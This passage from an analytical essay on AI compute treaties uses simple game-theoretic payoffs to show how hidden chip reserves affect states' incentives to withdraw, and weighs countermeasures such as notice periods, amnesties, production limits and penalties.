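| **A leaves** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both states do best if both stay. But a state that stays while the other leaves gets only 1, so a government that expects betrayal will leave too. If p is the chance that B stays, A should stay when

10p + 1(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which is true if p is above 60 percent. Reserves change the payoffs and therefore how much trust A needs:

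| A's expected payoff | No reserves | Both have known, protected reserves | A has a secret reserve that is ready to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A leaves | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Only B leaves | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both leave | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Trust in B needed for A to stay** | **60%** | **25%** | **A leaves anyway** |

Known reserves make the treaty more stable in this example. Each side can recover if the other leaves, and each knows that its rival can too, so neither gains as much by leaving first. A secret reserve protects its owner in the same way but does not deter the other side, which does not know about it. If the reserve is also fast enough to make leaving first worth more than the treaty, the owner will leave regardless of what it expects its rival to do.

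A slow secret reserve is less dangerous while it stays secret. If it raised only A's payoff from being left behind, from 1 to 3, A would need to be only 33 percent sure that B would stay in the treaty to stay in it too. But suppose B, which had no reserve and was 70 percent sure that A would stay, discovered A's reserve. If the discovery reduced B's confidence to 50 percent, B would leave, even if A had wanted the chips only as insurance.

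The game is most relevant when a treaty eliminates declared chips. If a state kept 5 million declared chips in use, 500,000 hidden H100e would save it only hours on a large training run, which is unlikely to change any payoff much. After governments had dismantled the industry, the same reserve could greatly raise the payoff from leaving first. The example also leaves out the danger from AI itself. A government that thought a race would probably end in disaster would value the bottom row of the table much less, and would stay in the treaty even with a large reserve.

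### Countermeasures

Friedman recommends withdrawal periods as part of a gradual agreement with limited inspections and reversible concessions. Advance notice would give other states time to negotiate or prepare, but it would also give a cheating state time to activate hidden chips. A reserve that took 120 days to start would be running two months before a six-month notice period ended. Inspections would therefore have to continue until the last day, and inspectors should look especially hard for new power connections and network equipment. Notice cannot help against a state that breaks the treaty without giving it, and it may not reveal what a departing state has prepared. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval limits but did not announce that it planned to turn support ships into carriers.

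An amnesty for late declarations could reduce the number of hidden chips, particularly those that companies had bought from smugglers. Fear of punishment might otherwise stop these companies from declaring the chips, and a government could later take them for its own reserve. But a permanent amnesty would let a state hide chips and declare them only when inspectors were close to finding them. In the earlier example of a fragile treaty, holding hidden chips was worth 67 points when discovery meant a loss of 100. If an amnesty reduced that loss to 20, holding them would be worth 80. A short amnesty at the start, closed to anyone already under investigation, would avoid most of this problem.

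Limits on chip production would make it harder for a state to prepare a legal breakout, but they would make existing hidden chips more valuable. In the earlier calculation for a state that had lost its declared chips, halving new production increased the time saved by a slow reserve from 43 days to 106. The limits would work best if governments first counted existing chips thoroughly. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, and MIRI's commentary warns that registering the largest data centres first could give states more time to hide the chips that smaller ones hold.

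States could also agree in advance what would happen if inspectors found a stockpile. Confiscating the hidden chips would not be enough, since a state that expected nothing worse would lose little by trying. The treaty could take away legal chips as well. If inspectors have a chance q of finding the reserve, and hidden and legal chips are equally valuable, hiding stops paying when the state would lose more than

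(1 − q) ÷ q

legal chips for each hidden one that inspectors find. At a 2 percent annual chance of discovery, or 18 percent over a decade, the penalty would have to be about five legal chips for each hidden one. At 10 percent a year, half a chip would be enough. Hidden chips may be worth more than legal ones if they are more likely to survive the treaty's collapse, so the penalty might have to be higher.

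Trade restrictions are another possible penalty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to persuade China to accept a deal. The same threat might help enforce a deal, although a different partner would have to enforce the United States' own compliance.

A moderate penalty is more believable than mutual destruction. Kokotajlo expects governments to handle lesser disputes with tariffs and diplomacy and to destroy data centres only as a last resort. A warehouse with 100,000 chips would probably count as a lesser dispute. If the only agreed response were to destroy both countries' data centres, the government that discovered the warehouse might keep quiet about it.
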